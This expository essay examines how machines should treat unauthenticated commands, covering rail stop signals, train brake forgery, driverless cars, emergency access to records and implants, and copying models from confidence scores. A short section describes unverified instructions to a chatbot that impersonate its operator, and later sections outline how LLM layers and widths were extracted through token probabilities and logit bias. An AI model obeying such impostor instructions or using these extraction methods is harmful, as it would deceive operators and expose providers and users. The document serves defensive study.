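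PKP PLK, the company that manages the national rail network, defended the signal. Its president, Ireneusz Merchel, said in a statement carried by Radio Kraków that the system had prevented many dangerous events. He said misuse was fairly common and delayed passenger trains by anything from under a minute to somewhat more than ten minutes. After a stop, he said, the dispatcher and the driver contact each other at once to check whether the alarm came from their area, and if it did not, the trains move on within minutes. The railway thus followed the asymmetric rule that anyone could stop a train, but staff had to check before it moved again.

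Merchel also maintained that such incidents never affect safety. But Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), says a later case risked a large-scale transport disaster. A 57-year-old man had used the signal for more than a year to stop trains on bridges in Wrocław, until officers caught him in the act on 3 April 2025. ABW does not explain how the disaster would have happened, and it mentions no injuries. But Merchel's figures describe the usual delay, and an attacker can pick a worse place to stop a train, such as a bridge.

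Adding authentication has taken years because both the railway and the train companies have to replace their radios. Merchel estimated the cost at about 200 million zloty, most of it for the train companies. In January 2025, the infrastructure ministry told parliament that PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could also handle a new stop signal that is harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The railway could not switch off the analog signal completely until digital radio was running, and the ministry could not give a date for that because PKP PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

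PKP PLK announced in *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) that digital radio would soon cover about 1,500 kilometers of line, and the current project is meant to cover about 13,800. The company says the new system greatly reduces the risk of unauthorized alarms, which it now calls one of the main flaws of the old system.

During the changeover, a train with only an old radio will not respond to a genuine alarm in the new format. The railway therefore has to keep sending and obeying the old signal until every train has a new radio, and until then a forger can use the old signal too.

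### A brake command that may do more than stop a train

US freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes at the rear on command (SecurityWeek, 2025). The radio link has a flaw, which is cataloged as CVE-2025-1727.

*End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the radio link between the two ends of a train relies on a checksum, which does not protect against forgery. An attacker within radio range can use a software-defined radio to create a valid brake command. As of September 2025, CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Siemens, which makes some of the affected devices, plans no software fix because the flaw is in the shared protocol. The railroads' trade association is working on new equipment.

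According to CISA, forged commands could bring a train to a sudden halt or make its brakes fail. Brake failure undermines the asymmetric rule, which assumes that a stop command can only stop the machine. The Polish signal only applies the emergency brake. If a stream of brake commands can overwhelm the brakes, accepting them from anyone also lets anyone keep the train from stopping. Before engineers let a machine accept stop commands without proof of identity, they need to show that no number or sequence of these commands can do anything except stop it.

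### Who may command a driverless car in California

According to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), a 2024 California law requires companies to give emergency responders a phone line and a voice device in each driverless car, through which they can reach a remote employee who can stop or move the car. Since July 2026, the detailed rules in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* have required companies with level 4 or 5 cars to certify that they meet these duties. The table lists the ways someone could command a car and, in its last column, what an impostor might need.

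| Route | Who may use it | What it can do | What an impostor might need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Emergency officials | Have remote staff stop or move a car | The number and a convincing story |
| Voice device | Emergency officials near the car | The same | A convincing story and access to the car |
| Geofencing message | Emergency officials who have arranged it with the company | Send the fleet out of an area or keep it away | A message that the company takes for an official's |
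| Override system, if the car has one | Police and firefighters | Stop or move the car | The method that responders learn in training |

The rules mostly address the risk of refusing a rescuer. Staff must answer both the voice device and the phone within 30 seconds, and they must know the car's situation. A company has two minutes after a geofencing message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but this limit doesn't cover the time the cars take to leave. The California DMV's announcement of the rules lists access to manual overrides among the requirements, but the rule on overrides applies only "if" a car has such a system.

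The provisions on the phone line and voice device set deadlines for answering but describe no check on who is calling. Companies must separately certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". Those defenses may not help against a caller who pretends to be a police officer and persuades an employee to move a car, because the employee's command is genuine.

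Geofencing messages are easier to authenticate. When an official wants to start sending them, the company has 30 business days to supply the information the official needs, and it could use that time to issue passwords or digital keys. A phone line must serve any officer who happens to be at a crash, so it cannot rely on credentials issued in advance. The company could call back through the local dispatch center, which would stop many impostors but take time. It could also stop the car at the caller's request and call back only before moving it, following the asymmetric rule.

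According to the law firm Covington (2026), a company's plan for first responders must explain how to remove its cars from the road, and the company must support training. Because so many people need these instructions, an attacker could probably get them too, so keeping them secret is no substitute for checking the identity of whoever uses them.

### What remote staff may do

A company can also limit the damage by restricting the commands its own staff may give. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the accompanying definitions, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. An assistant may send the car advice, a new goal or an order to enter a minimal risk condition, but may not drive it. A remote driver can steer, brake and accelerate in real time and needs the right class of license.

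This difference matters when an impostor deceives the employee. If an assistant is persuaded to send the car to another street, the car's own software still checks for pedestrians on the way, but an impostor who persuades a remote driver may get around that protection. Restricting authorization therefore reduces the harm from authentication mistakes. It also makes the system less useful in an unusual emergency, when a firefighter may need the car to do something its software will not do by itself.

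### Gestures and uniforms

Police officers also direct traffic by hand, and a driverless car needs a learned component to interpret their signals. It might learn that a person in uniform with a raised palm wants traffic to stop, but it cannot tell from a camera image whether the uniform is real. It may classify a plainclothes officer as an ordinary pedestrian, or someone who has bought a reflective vest as an official.

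The asymmetric rule works fairly well for hand signals. If someone stands in front of a car with a raised palm, it should stop whether or not the person is an officer. Waving the car through a red light is more like ordering a restart, because a false signal could send it into cross traffic. The car can look for other evidence, such as a patrol car with flashing lights, or ask remote staff to confirm the signal. But the staff see the same images as the car, and many requests at once can overwhelm them, as happened during the 2025 San Francisco outage.

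A company also has a legal reason not to obey every gesture. Under AB 1777, police can issue a notice of noncompliance for an autonomous vehicle (Assemblymember Ting's office, 2024), so a company could receive one if its car follows an impostor through a red light. But in California, if a driverless heavy truck needs a detour, its remote staff must follow directions from traffic control personnel as well as first responders. Some traffic control personnel may well be road workers, whose vests and signs are easy to buy.

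### A car on a rail crossing

The asymmetric rule fails if the place where a machine stops is dangerous. Suppose someone tells a robotaxi to stop, and it does so on a rail crossing. It now needs proof of identity before it may restart. A train at 60 miles per hour covers half a mile in the 30 seconds that California allows for answering the voice device, and the remote employee would then have to check the caller's identity. A needless stop here could do as much harm as ignoring a real alarm.

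One answer is to change what the stop command means. The car could clear the crossing before it stops or, if it has already stopped there, move a few meters without anyone's permission. Proof of identity would then be needed only to resume the trip. Moving the car will usually be safe if its sensors show a clear path. It could still be dangerous if a firefighter gave the stop command after seeing someone trapped under the car, where the sensors might not detect them.

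*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a person may override a machine's refusal, such as a car's refusal to move. A user may override a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects other people. In an emergency, the user may also override a refusal that protects the machine. A passenger on the crossing could therefore order the car to scrape past a concrete post, but not to drive at a pedestrian.

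Under this proposal, the person must supply authorization for the override and accept liability for it. This may make an ordinary passenger hesitate, but it does little to deter an impostor who gives a false name, so it cannot replace authentication. All ten of the paper's examples are requests to do something, such as make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital faster. None is an order to stop, so the proposal does not settle whether a machine should ever refuse one.

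### Repeated malicious stops

The man in Wrocław showed another weakness of the rule, which is that it doesn't limit how many stops one person can cause. Each stop may do little harm, but if staff need ten minutes to check an alarm and an attacker sends a new one every ten minutes, the train may never get anywhere.

Ignoring the signal after the first few stops could mean missing a real emergency, as with switching off a home alarm that keeps sounding. It is safer for the train to proceed slowly, provided the driver can see far enough ahead to stop. Engineers can also restore some of the limits of a physical button by shortening the signal's range, so that it stops fewer trains, or by recording where each signal came from. PKP PLK reports every unauthorized signal to the police and the telecommunications regulator, but catching the man in Wrocław still took more than a year.

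The case for authentication gets stronger as the share of forged requests rises. In the earlier example, nine requests in ten were forgeries, and a check that rejected 2% of genuine requests did more harm than good. If 99 in 100 are forgeries, the expected loss per request is 0.99 without the check and 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.2 with it, so the check is worthwhile. A railway can therefore be right to accept stop signals without authentication for decades, then require it once enough people have learned to forge them.

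### Requests for caution in language models

A language model can receive commands without proof of identity too. Suppose a pharmacy offers a chatbot and has instructed the model not to recommend drug doses. A message in the conversation then claims to come from the pharmacy, and the model cannot verify this. The model can usually follow an instruction that adds caution, such as referring all questions about children to a pharmacist, regardless of who wrote it. But it should require proof before following an instruction that lifts the ban on recommending doses, because an impostor could use such an instruction to get an answer that harms someone.

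Extra caution can cause harm, as can a stop command. Referring questions to a pharmacist does little harm when the pharmacy is open. At night, it could delay help for a parent who needs to know whether a child who has swallowed some tablets needs an ambulance. The model should therefore not follow an unverified instruction to withhold emergency advice, even one framed as a precaution.

### Remote shutdown of AI chips

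With a remote shutdown for AI chips, unlike most stop commands, a false stop could do far more harm than a delay in obeying a genuine one. A government might want chipmakers to build in a shutdown so that it could disable chips that smugglers had taken abroad. But someone who stole the key for the shutdown command, or found a flaw in the way chips check it, might disable every data center that uses them, including those that hospitals and power companies depend on. Accepting a stop from anyone would be reckless, and even a strong check would concentrate a great deal of risk in one key.

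Designers could reduce this risk by giving each chip a different key, or by requiring two separate organizations to approve a shutdown. They could also replace the shutdown command with a license that each chip must regularly renew to keep working. Attackers would then have no stop command to forge, but they could still stop the chips by blocking renewals, and a long network failure could have the same effect. Such a chip is fail-secure, so its owner loses the use of it when renewals fail.

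None of these designs would satisfy a buyer who does not want the government to be authorized to send shutdown commands at all, because authentication can only prove that a command came from the government.

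## Emergency access to medical devices and patient records

A stop command moves a machine to one state, such as a train standing still. Emergency medical care may require much broader access, because a doctor with an unconscious patient may have to read the whole medical record or change the settings of an implanted defibrillator.

Break-glass access lets someone use a system in an emergency without the usual permission. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can break but not without leaving a trace. The person claims that there is an emergency, often by clicking a button and typing a reason, and the system grants access at once. It also alerts a supervisor or privacy officer and records what the person reads or changes. A reviewer later checks whether the emergency was real.

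The asymmetric rule for stop commands helps little here, because the same access that lets a doctor correct a defibrillator's settings also lets an attacker switch off its treatment.

Sometimes it is best not to use a lock. Owners of public defibrillators sometimes lock them in cabinets for fear of theft. The Red Cross's *Ease of Access to Stored AEDs* advises leaving the cabinets unlocked, because theft appears to be rare, while a lock delays rescuers and people can injure themselves trying to force it. But someone who gains unauthorized access to a medical record or an implant can do more harm than a thief who takes one defibrillator.

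### Opening patient records

Hospitals often use staff roles, such as nurse or surgeon, to decide which records each person may open, but nobody can predict exactly who will treat a patient. The thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* argues that clinicians therefore need a way to bypass these rules in an emergency, and that the availability of information then comes before privacy.

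A doctor who uses break-glass access to open a record has still logged in. The hospital has relaxed authorization but kept authentication, so it knows who opened each record and can discipline a nurse who looked up a neighbor. Discipline cannot undo the disclosure, so reviewing access afterward protects privacy mainly by deterring misuse, which works only if misuse is likely to be discovered.

Misuse of emergency access is harder to find when staff also use it for routine work, because a snooper's activity looks like everyone else's. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access rules. It found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The study is twenty years old and covers one system, so it does not show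 how common the problem is today, but it suggests that staff turn to emergency access for routine work when the ordinary rules fit that work badly.

A hospital could train a model to flag suspicious entries so that reviewers do not have to read the whole log. The model's usefulness depends heavily on the number of emergency accesses. Suppose staff use emergency access 10,000 times a month, 20 of them improperly, and the model flags 90% of improper uses and 2% of proper ones. It flags 18 improper uses and about 200 proper ones (0.02 × 9,980), so only about 8% of its alerts are correct. If better rules for ordinary access cut the total to 1,000, with the same 20 improper uses, the model flags 18 improper uses and about 20 proper ones, and nearly half of its alerts are correct. To do as well with 10,000 accesses, it would have to flag only 0.2% of proper uses.

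Such a low rate may be hard to reach, because these detectors look for unusual behavior and emergencies are unusual. A doctor who opens an unfamiliar patient's record at three in the morning may be snooping or treating an emergency. If the detector was trained on a log in which staff often used emergency access for routine work, a snooper who uses the button during a busy shift will look normal.

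It may therefore be more effective to make exceptions rarer. Under *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, guidance for Norway's health sector, access depends on both the employee's role and a decision to treat the particular patient. The system may automatically record the usual reason for access, medical care. A doctor whose ward has just admitted a patient should then not need the emergency button.

### Strangers and implanted defibrillators

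An implantable defibrillator detects dangerous heart rhythms and gives a shock to restore a normal one. Doctors use a device called a programmer to read its data and change its settings by radio. Suppose a patient collapses abroad, where the local doctor has no account with the patient's hospital. The implant then cannot distinguish the doctor from a stranger with the same equipment.

Emergency access to an implant may therefore have to work without authentication or authorization. A later review then loses most of its value, because the log may not identify anyone to discipline and a review cannot undo a fatal shock. Patients cannot avoid the risk either. *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning et al., 2010) points out that people can turn off an external device, but an implant stays in use even when they are unconscious.

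Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, showed that the threat was technically real by carrying out several attacks on a defibrillator that had been on the US market since 2003. They worked out part of its radio protocol with an oscilloscope and a software radio. Schneier, in *Hacking Medical Devices*, reports that an attacker could leave the implant unable to respond to dangerous heart rhythms, or make it deliver a shock that could cause a lethal rhythm. Halperin and colleagues nevertheless considered the risk to patients low and said that nobody should refuse a defibrillator because of it.

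A doctor can disable an implant's radio link to keep attackers out, as happened with former US vice president Dick Cheney's heart implant, but this also prevents rescuers from using the link. Passwords can also delay rescuers. The patent *Authentication of external devices to implantable medical devices using biometric measurements* notes that an emergency crew may lose vital time if it has to search a database, ask the patient for a password or go through a handbag.

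Patients may also dislike a security system that works. Denning and colleagues interviewed 13 people with heart implants about mock-ups of eight systems and found that some technically workable ones were undesirable to patients. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common such objections are. But if a system relies on something the patient must carry, a patient who dislikes it may leave the item at home, and the system could then lock out the doctor.

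The table compares some of the proposals. The fingerprint scheme comes from *Finger-to-Heart(F2H)*, and its weakness in the table is an inference.

| Scheme | What the rescuer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Password or card | Gets it from the patient or a database | The patient may be unconscious or the card lost |
| Worn shield that blocks unauthorized radio signals | Gets the shield's approval or takes it off | The patient has to wear it, and its jamming can disturb other radios |
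| Key that the implant sends out as sound | Holds a receiver close to the body | The sound source must sit about 1 cm under the skin |
| Fingerprint | Scans the patient's finger | A fingerprint never changes, so a copy stays useful |
| Heartbeat matching | Touches the patient with the programmer for about 15 seconds | The scheme needs a usable heartbeat |

### Matching heartbeats

Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar (2013) proposed the heartbeat scheme in *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)*. It gives a programmer access only while the programmer is touching the patient. Someone that close could already harm the patient in other ways, so this access gives an attacker little extra power. The scheme works because the time between heartbeats varies slightly and unpredictably, and two devices on the same body can measure the same variation.

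1. The implant and the programmer set up an encrypted radio channel with its own random label. Neither device knows yet who is at the other end.
2. Both time the same 15 heartbeats. They write each interval as an eight-digit binary number and keep the last four digits, which are close to random. This gives each device 60 bits.
3. Each device sends a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It fixes the device's reading and the channel's label without revealing the reading.
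4. The implant opens its envelope first. If the two readings are close, the programmer opens its own.
5. The implant compares the readings and grants or refuses access. After a refusal, it waits for the length of a full reading before it accepts another attempt.

The envelopes prevent an attacker between the two devices from passing the programmer's reading on to the implant. The programmer's envelope contains the label of its channel with the attacker, which differs from the label of the attacker's channel with the implant. Revealing the readings at the end is harmless because the next attempt uses new heartbeats.

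The implant's and programmer's readings never match perfectly. Rostami and colleagues estimated the error rates from public heart recordings of nearly 600 people, using two electrode positions to stand in for an implant and a programmer. Each bit from a genuine programmer has a 0.9% to 8% chance of being wrong, depending on its position in the number. A genuine programmer therefore makes about two errors in 60 bits, compared with about 30 for someone guessing. The implant gives more weight to errors in the more reliable bits. With the chosen settings, it refuses one genuine attempt in 10,000 and accepts about 2.7 guesses in a billion. Timing the heartbeats takes 11 to 15 seconds.

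The paper now has an erratum, according to its authors' lab, but a rough check supports the order of magnitude. If the implant simply allowed up to nine wrong bits, it would refuse fewer than one genuine attempt in 10,000, and a guess would succeed about once in 65 million tries. The weighting improves on that. With a 2.7 in a billion chance of success per guess, an attacker who stayed within radio range and guessed twice a minute for a year would have about a 0.3% chance of gaining access.

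An attacker can also get in without guessing. According to Rostami and colleagues, *Balancing Security and Utility in Medical Devices?* (Rostami, Burleson and colleagues, 2013) exposed serious cryptographic flaws in two earlier heartbeat schemes. Rushanan, Foo Kune and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation of ECG use in Cryptography for Implantable Medical Devices* that H2H depends on the assumption that nobody can measure the heartbeat intervals without touching the patient. Skin changes color slightly with each heartbeat, so a camera can measure a person's pulse.

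Rostami and colleagues tested this objection by filming the faces of four people for two minutes each, from about 50 centimeters away, at 30 frames per second. Close to half of the relevant bits obtained from the video were wrong, which is no better than guessing. But they could not reproduce the more accurate readings that an earlier team had reported with a slower camera, and that team did not answer their request for its data. The failure of one camera setup in 2013 does not rule out success with faster cameras or with learned components that extract a pulse from video more precisely. A hacked smartwatch might be a greater danger, since it already touches the patient's skin.

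### When a detector decides that there is an emergency

H2H makes an exception when a patient's heartbeat has gone flat or lost most of its randomness. The implant then gives any programmer access, because there is no usable heartbeat signal to match. Rostami and colleagues argue that in such a crisis the risk of medical failure greatly outweighs the risk of an attack, and that the distorted signal is easy to recognize.

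The argument is convincing if the emergency is real, but the implant grants access whenever its detector signals an emergency, so false positives open it too. Nobody is responsible for these false positives, whereas with ordinary break-glass access, a person claims there is an emergency and may be held accountable for that claim.

A manufacturer might use a learned detector to recognize more kinds of emergency, such as a dangerous heart rhythm or a sudden collapse, but the detector would probably make more mistakes than a check for a flat signal. In 2023 an alarm industry group warned that iPhones and Apple Watches were calling 911 when there was no emergency, often because their owners were skiing or exercising (Security Today, *Security Industry Alarm Coalition (SIAC) Issues Warning About Apple Device False Alarms*). A mistaken detection by an implant would be more serious than a call that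 wastes a dispatcher's time, because it would let strangers change the implant's settings.

Suppose a learned detector checks the patient once a minute, is wrong once in 100,000 checks, and leaves the implant open for ten minutes each time. It would open the implant by mistake about five times a year. An attacker who tried at a random moment would find it open with a probability of

10 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000.

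This is about 37,000 times the chance of guessing the heartbeats. Almost all of the scheme's security would then depend on the detector, however good the cryptography is.

The manufacturer might still be right to accept this. Few patients ever have an attacker nearby, and an attacker would have to arrive during one of five short periods in a year. But that reasoning fails if the attacker can cause the false detection, as with the forged emergencies Mosenia describes. An attacker might be able to do this by frightening the patient or making them run.

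The implant could still limit access when the detector reports an emergency. It could drop the heartbeat match but accept only a very short-range signal, so that the rescuer has to be beside the patient. It could also unlock only the functions that an emergency crew needs. Both limits would preserve some security if the detector wrongly reports an emergency, but the second could obstruct a doctor who needs an unusual setting.

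### US guidance and automated insulin delivery

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the security of many medical devices before they go on sale. Its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), has no section on emergency access. Its recommendations are not binding, although Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check their practices against them. US law separately requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to show reasonable assurance that the devices are secure.

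The guidance recommends that devices "deny by default", a rule that on its own would stop a doctor abroad from accessing a patient's implant in an emergency. But it also tells manufacturers to consider how a device should respond when authentication fails, and to ensure that measures against security risks do not create new safety risks, or vice versa. Because it treats delayed or denied care as a safety matter, a manufacturer that follows it should assess the danger of locking out a rescuer. The guidance leaves the choice of access scheme to the manufacturer.

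One of the guidance's examples would suit emergencies. A programmer could get extra privileges by sending a near-field signal, which works only at very short range, so a more distant radio device cannot physically produce it. The guidance also recommends physical actions, such as pressing a switch, to authorize operations that could cause harm if the device accepted them without authentication.

FDA's security objectives generally apply to devices that contain AI. An automated insulin delivery system, for example, has a glucose monitor, a pump and software that sets the dose, which may include a learned component. FDA's guidance warns that forged data sent from the monitor to the pump could harm the patient, so the pump should check that readings are authentic. Because this check shows only that nobody has altered the data, the guidance also recommends checking that values fall within safe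 limits. A faulty sensor can send an authentic reading that is wrong, and the learned component may then set a dangerous dose.

The pump also needs a plan for readings that fail the check. Accepting them may let an attacker control the dose, but rejecting them leaves the software without a current blood sugar reading. The pump could then enter a degraded mode, in which it sounds an alarm and returns to a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance. Emergency access is a smaller problem than with a defibrillator, because many pumps sit outside the body and a paramedic can disconnect one from an unconscious patient. But in FDA's example, even someone with the patient's own credentials should not be able to change medication doses if that function is reserved for the healthcare provider.

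A learned component that halts insulin when it predicts low blood sugar can only stop the pump. If a manufacturer also let that component unlock the pump's settings for anyone nearby, each false prediction of low blood sugar would let strangers change the patient's settings.

A manufacturer following the guidance may miss this difference when it updates the software. Under the guidance, manufacturers can submit less documentation for changes that are generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including changes to an algorithm that leave the device's architecture, software structure and connections the same. This is reasonable for most algorithms, but retraining a detector that unlocks the device could make the device unlock ten times as often without changing any of those things. FDA says it will still consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a manufacturer should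 measure how often the retrained detector unlocks the device by mistake before reporting the change as minor.

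## Confidence scores as a way to copy a model

A hospital that rents a tumor detector over the internet sends in scans and receives answers. These often come with a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A competitor with an ordinary account can use the scores it receives to copy the detector.

### Why safety depends on honest scores

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. To measure a model's calibration error, researchers group its predictions by score, compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector gives 100 scans a score of 0.9 and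 gets 80 right, then gives another 100 a score of 0.6 and gets 60 right. Each group holds half the scans, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. A simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores (logits) by a single number before converting them into probabilities. This keeps the answers in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), some newer kinds of model lose calibration so slowly on unfamiliar data that their loss of accuracy probably matters more.

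A hospital can use calibrated scores to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. It can also reject some unfamiliar inputs, such as a scan of the wrong organ, although an overconfident model may give such inputs high scores too.

A car can use confidence scores to combine its sensors' readings. Suppose a pedestrian is as likely to be present as not, the camera gives a probability of 0.4, the radar gives 0.8, and their errors are independent. The combined odds are (0.4/0.6) × (0.8/0.2) = 2.67, a probability of 0.73, so the car should brake. If each sensor reported only its more likely answer, the car would have one "no" and one "yes" and could not weigh them by confidence.

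### Solving for a model's parameters

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can recover a simple model completely from its confidence scores. Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the sum t into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−t). Anyone who sees p can calculate t, because t equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the weights and bias. A model with d features has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

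Take a model with two features, weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs.

| Input | Score | Log-odds | Score rounded to one decimal | Log-odds from the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

The first query gives the bias, 0.5. Subtracting it from the other two log-odds gives the weights, 2 and −1, so the attacker has the whole model. With rounded scores, the same steps give a bias of about 0.41 and weights of about (1.79, −0.81). These parameters are wrong, but the copy still agrees with the original on about 98.5% of inputs (its fidelity) if both features vary evenly between −1 and 1.

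Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy models of this type, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. They also copied a model for recognizing handwritten digits that they had trained in their own account on Amazon's service, which took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data.

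Large networks have too many parameters to solve for in this way, so a copier trains a new model to imitate a large network's scores. The scores for the lower-ranked answers can help. If a detector gives 0.60 to "cyst", 0.35 to "benign tumor" and 0.05 to "malignant tumor", the copier can see which conditions the detector treats as similar, information that the label "cyst" alone doesn't contain.

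### Token probabilities in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its last layer takes an internal list of numbers and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the internal list is the model's hidden width, which companies often keep secret. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer computes each list of 100,000 scores from only 4,096 numbers.

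As a result, once an attacker has collected 4,096 independent lists of scores, every further list is a weighted sum of those. The attacker can find the width by sending random prompts until new lists are all weighted sums of earlier ones, then counting the independent lists. The collected outputs also give the last layer's weights, apart from a linear transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

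*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users make chosen tokens more or less likely with an option called "logit bias". The researchers could work through the whole vocabulary by pushing four tokens at a time into the top five and comparing them with the token that was originally first.

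They found that two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and extracted their last layers for $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. They withheld those widths at OpenAI's request, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who discovered the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

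One layer is a small part of a language model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the rest. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, and providers began to restrict logit bias. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped users from combining two options to get probabilities for the tokens of the prompt. Restricting logit bias also hinders honest developers, who use it to keep a model's output within limits, such as a fixed list of answers.

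Providers still provide some token probabilities. According to *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), commercial language models return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and specialized classifiers return scores in the same way. A clinic's software can therefore check how strongly a model prefers "yes" to "no", though a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the same answer differently.

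### Training data and trick inputs

Scores can also help with membership inference, which means working out whether a record was in the training data, because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (Ezzeddine, 2024) describes an attack that uses "shadow models", which imitate the target. The attacker knows which records trained the shadow models and can therefore learn how scores differ between those records and others. A low score for the correct answer suggests that a record was not in the target's training data.

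Suppose a detector gives a score above 0.99 to 90% of its training scans and 60% of other scans, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbor's scan was used in training. A score above 0.99 raises that probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. A lower score reduces it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, so the attacker learns more from a low score than from a high one.

Copying a model first can reduce the number of queries to the original that other attacks need. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by model inversion would have taken around 800,000 queries to the original. They copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed the faces on their own computer.

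An attacker can also use a copy to search in private for images that the original will misclassify. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a copy with about 80% fidelity was enough. If the original is a car's pedestrian detector, keeping it secret protects people on the street as well as the manufacturer's investment. Hiding the scores can therefore serve safety too, which makes the conflict harder to settle by putting safety first.

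### Rounding the scores

In tests on logistic regression with several possible answers, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on copying. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from only the model's top answers. Some decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, were much harder to copy when scores were rounded to three or four decimals.

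An attacker can also get around rounding with more queries. If they adjust an input until the rounded score changes from 0.6 to 0.7, they know the exact score at that point is 0.65.

The hospital loses little if the vendor rounds to two decimals. Rounding to one decimal does more harm, because important decisions often depend on scores close to 0 or 1. Suppose the hospital wants a radiologist to check every scan with at least a 2% chance of showing a tumor. A score of 0.04 becomes 0.0, so the hospital can't tell that scan from one with almost no risk. The vendor could instead report ranges that match the hospital's decisions, such as "under 2%" and "2% to 10%".

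### Returning only the top answer

If a vendor hides the scores completely, attackers can still copy the model from its answers, but they may need many more queries. The first three rows of the table give averages from Tramèr and colleagues. The last row comes from Carlini and colleagues and assumes that the attacker can still use logit bias.

| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with top answers only |
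|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two answers | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several answers | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9% fidelity) | 108,200 (about 99.2% fidelity) |
| One token's score in a language model | 0.25 | 3.7 |

Making an attacker send fifty times as many queries does little to protect a model if each query is cheap. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the cost of copying the simplest model rises from about 2 cents to about a dollar.

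In the earlier example, a thief who sees only the answers can find the inputs at which the answer flips, but a model with weights (4, −2) and a bias of 1 flips at the same inputs as the original. The thief cannot tell from the answers which of the two is correct, so the copy also lacks reliable confidence scores until the thief calibrates it on other data.

For some image classifiers, hiding the confidence scores hardly hinders copying. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, trained small copies of a model that sorts photographs into 100 categories. With 50,000 queries, copies trained on the scores were right 47.3% of the time, compared with 47.0% for copies trained on the top answers. The original model was so overconfident that its scores gave almost no information beyond its top answers.

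This suggests that fixing overconfidence could make a model easier to copy. When Ullah and Khojasteh softened a model's confidence scores with a temperature of 4, the copies improved by 4.7 percentage points. But that temperature was too high for good calibration, because the typical score fell to 0.42 while the model was right 71% of the time. A temperature of 2 improved the copies by only 0.9 points, and on a dataset with ten categories, softening did not improve them at all.

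The hospital loses much more than the thief in such a case, since it can no longer pass doubtful scans to a doctor, reject unfamiliar ones or combine the detector with other tests. The vendor could restore some of this by adding a third answer, "refer to a doctor". But the vendor would then choose the threshold for referral, and a hospital with few radiologists may need a different threshold from a hospital with many. Attackers could still learn from the answers, and from written output or explanations if the service provides them.

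### Adding noise

A vendor can also return slightly wrong scores. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the logits, but only for accounts that a detector has flagged as possible copiers. In one test, they set the noise so that an image classifier would keep about 75% of its accuracy.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the service | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy of three copies | 59.7% to 61.0% | 49.3% to 51.5% |

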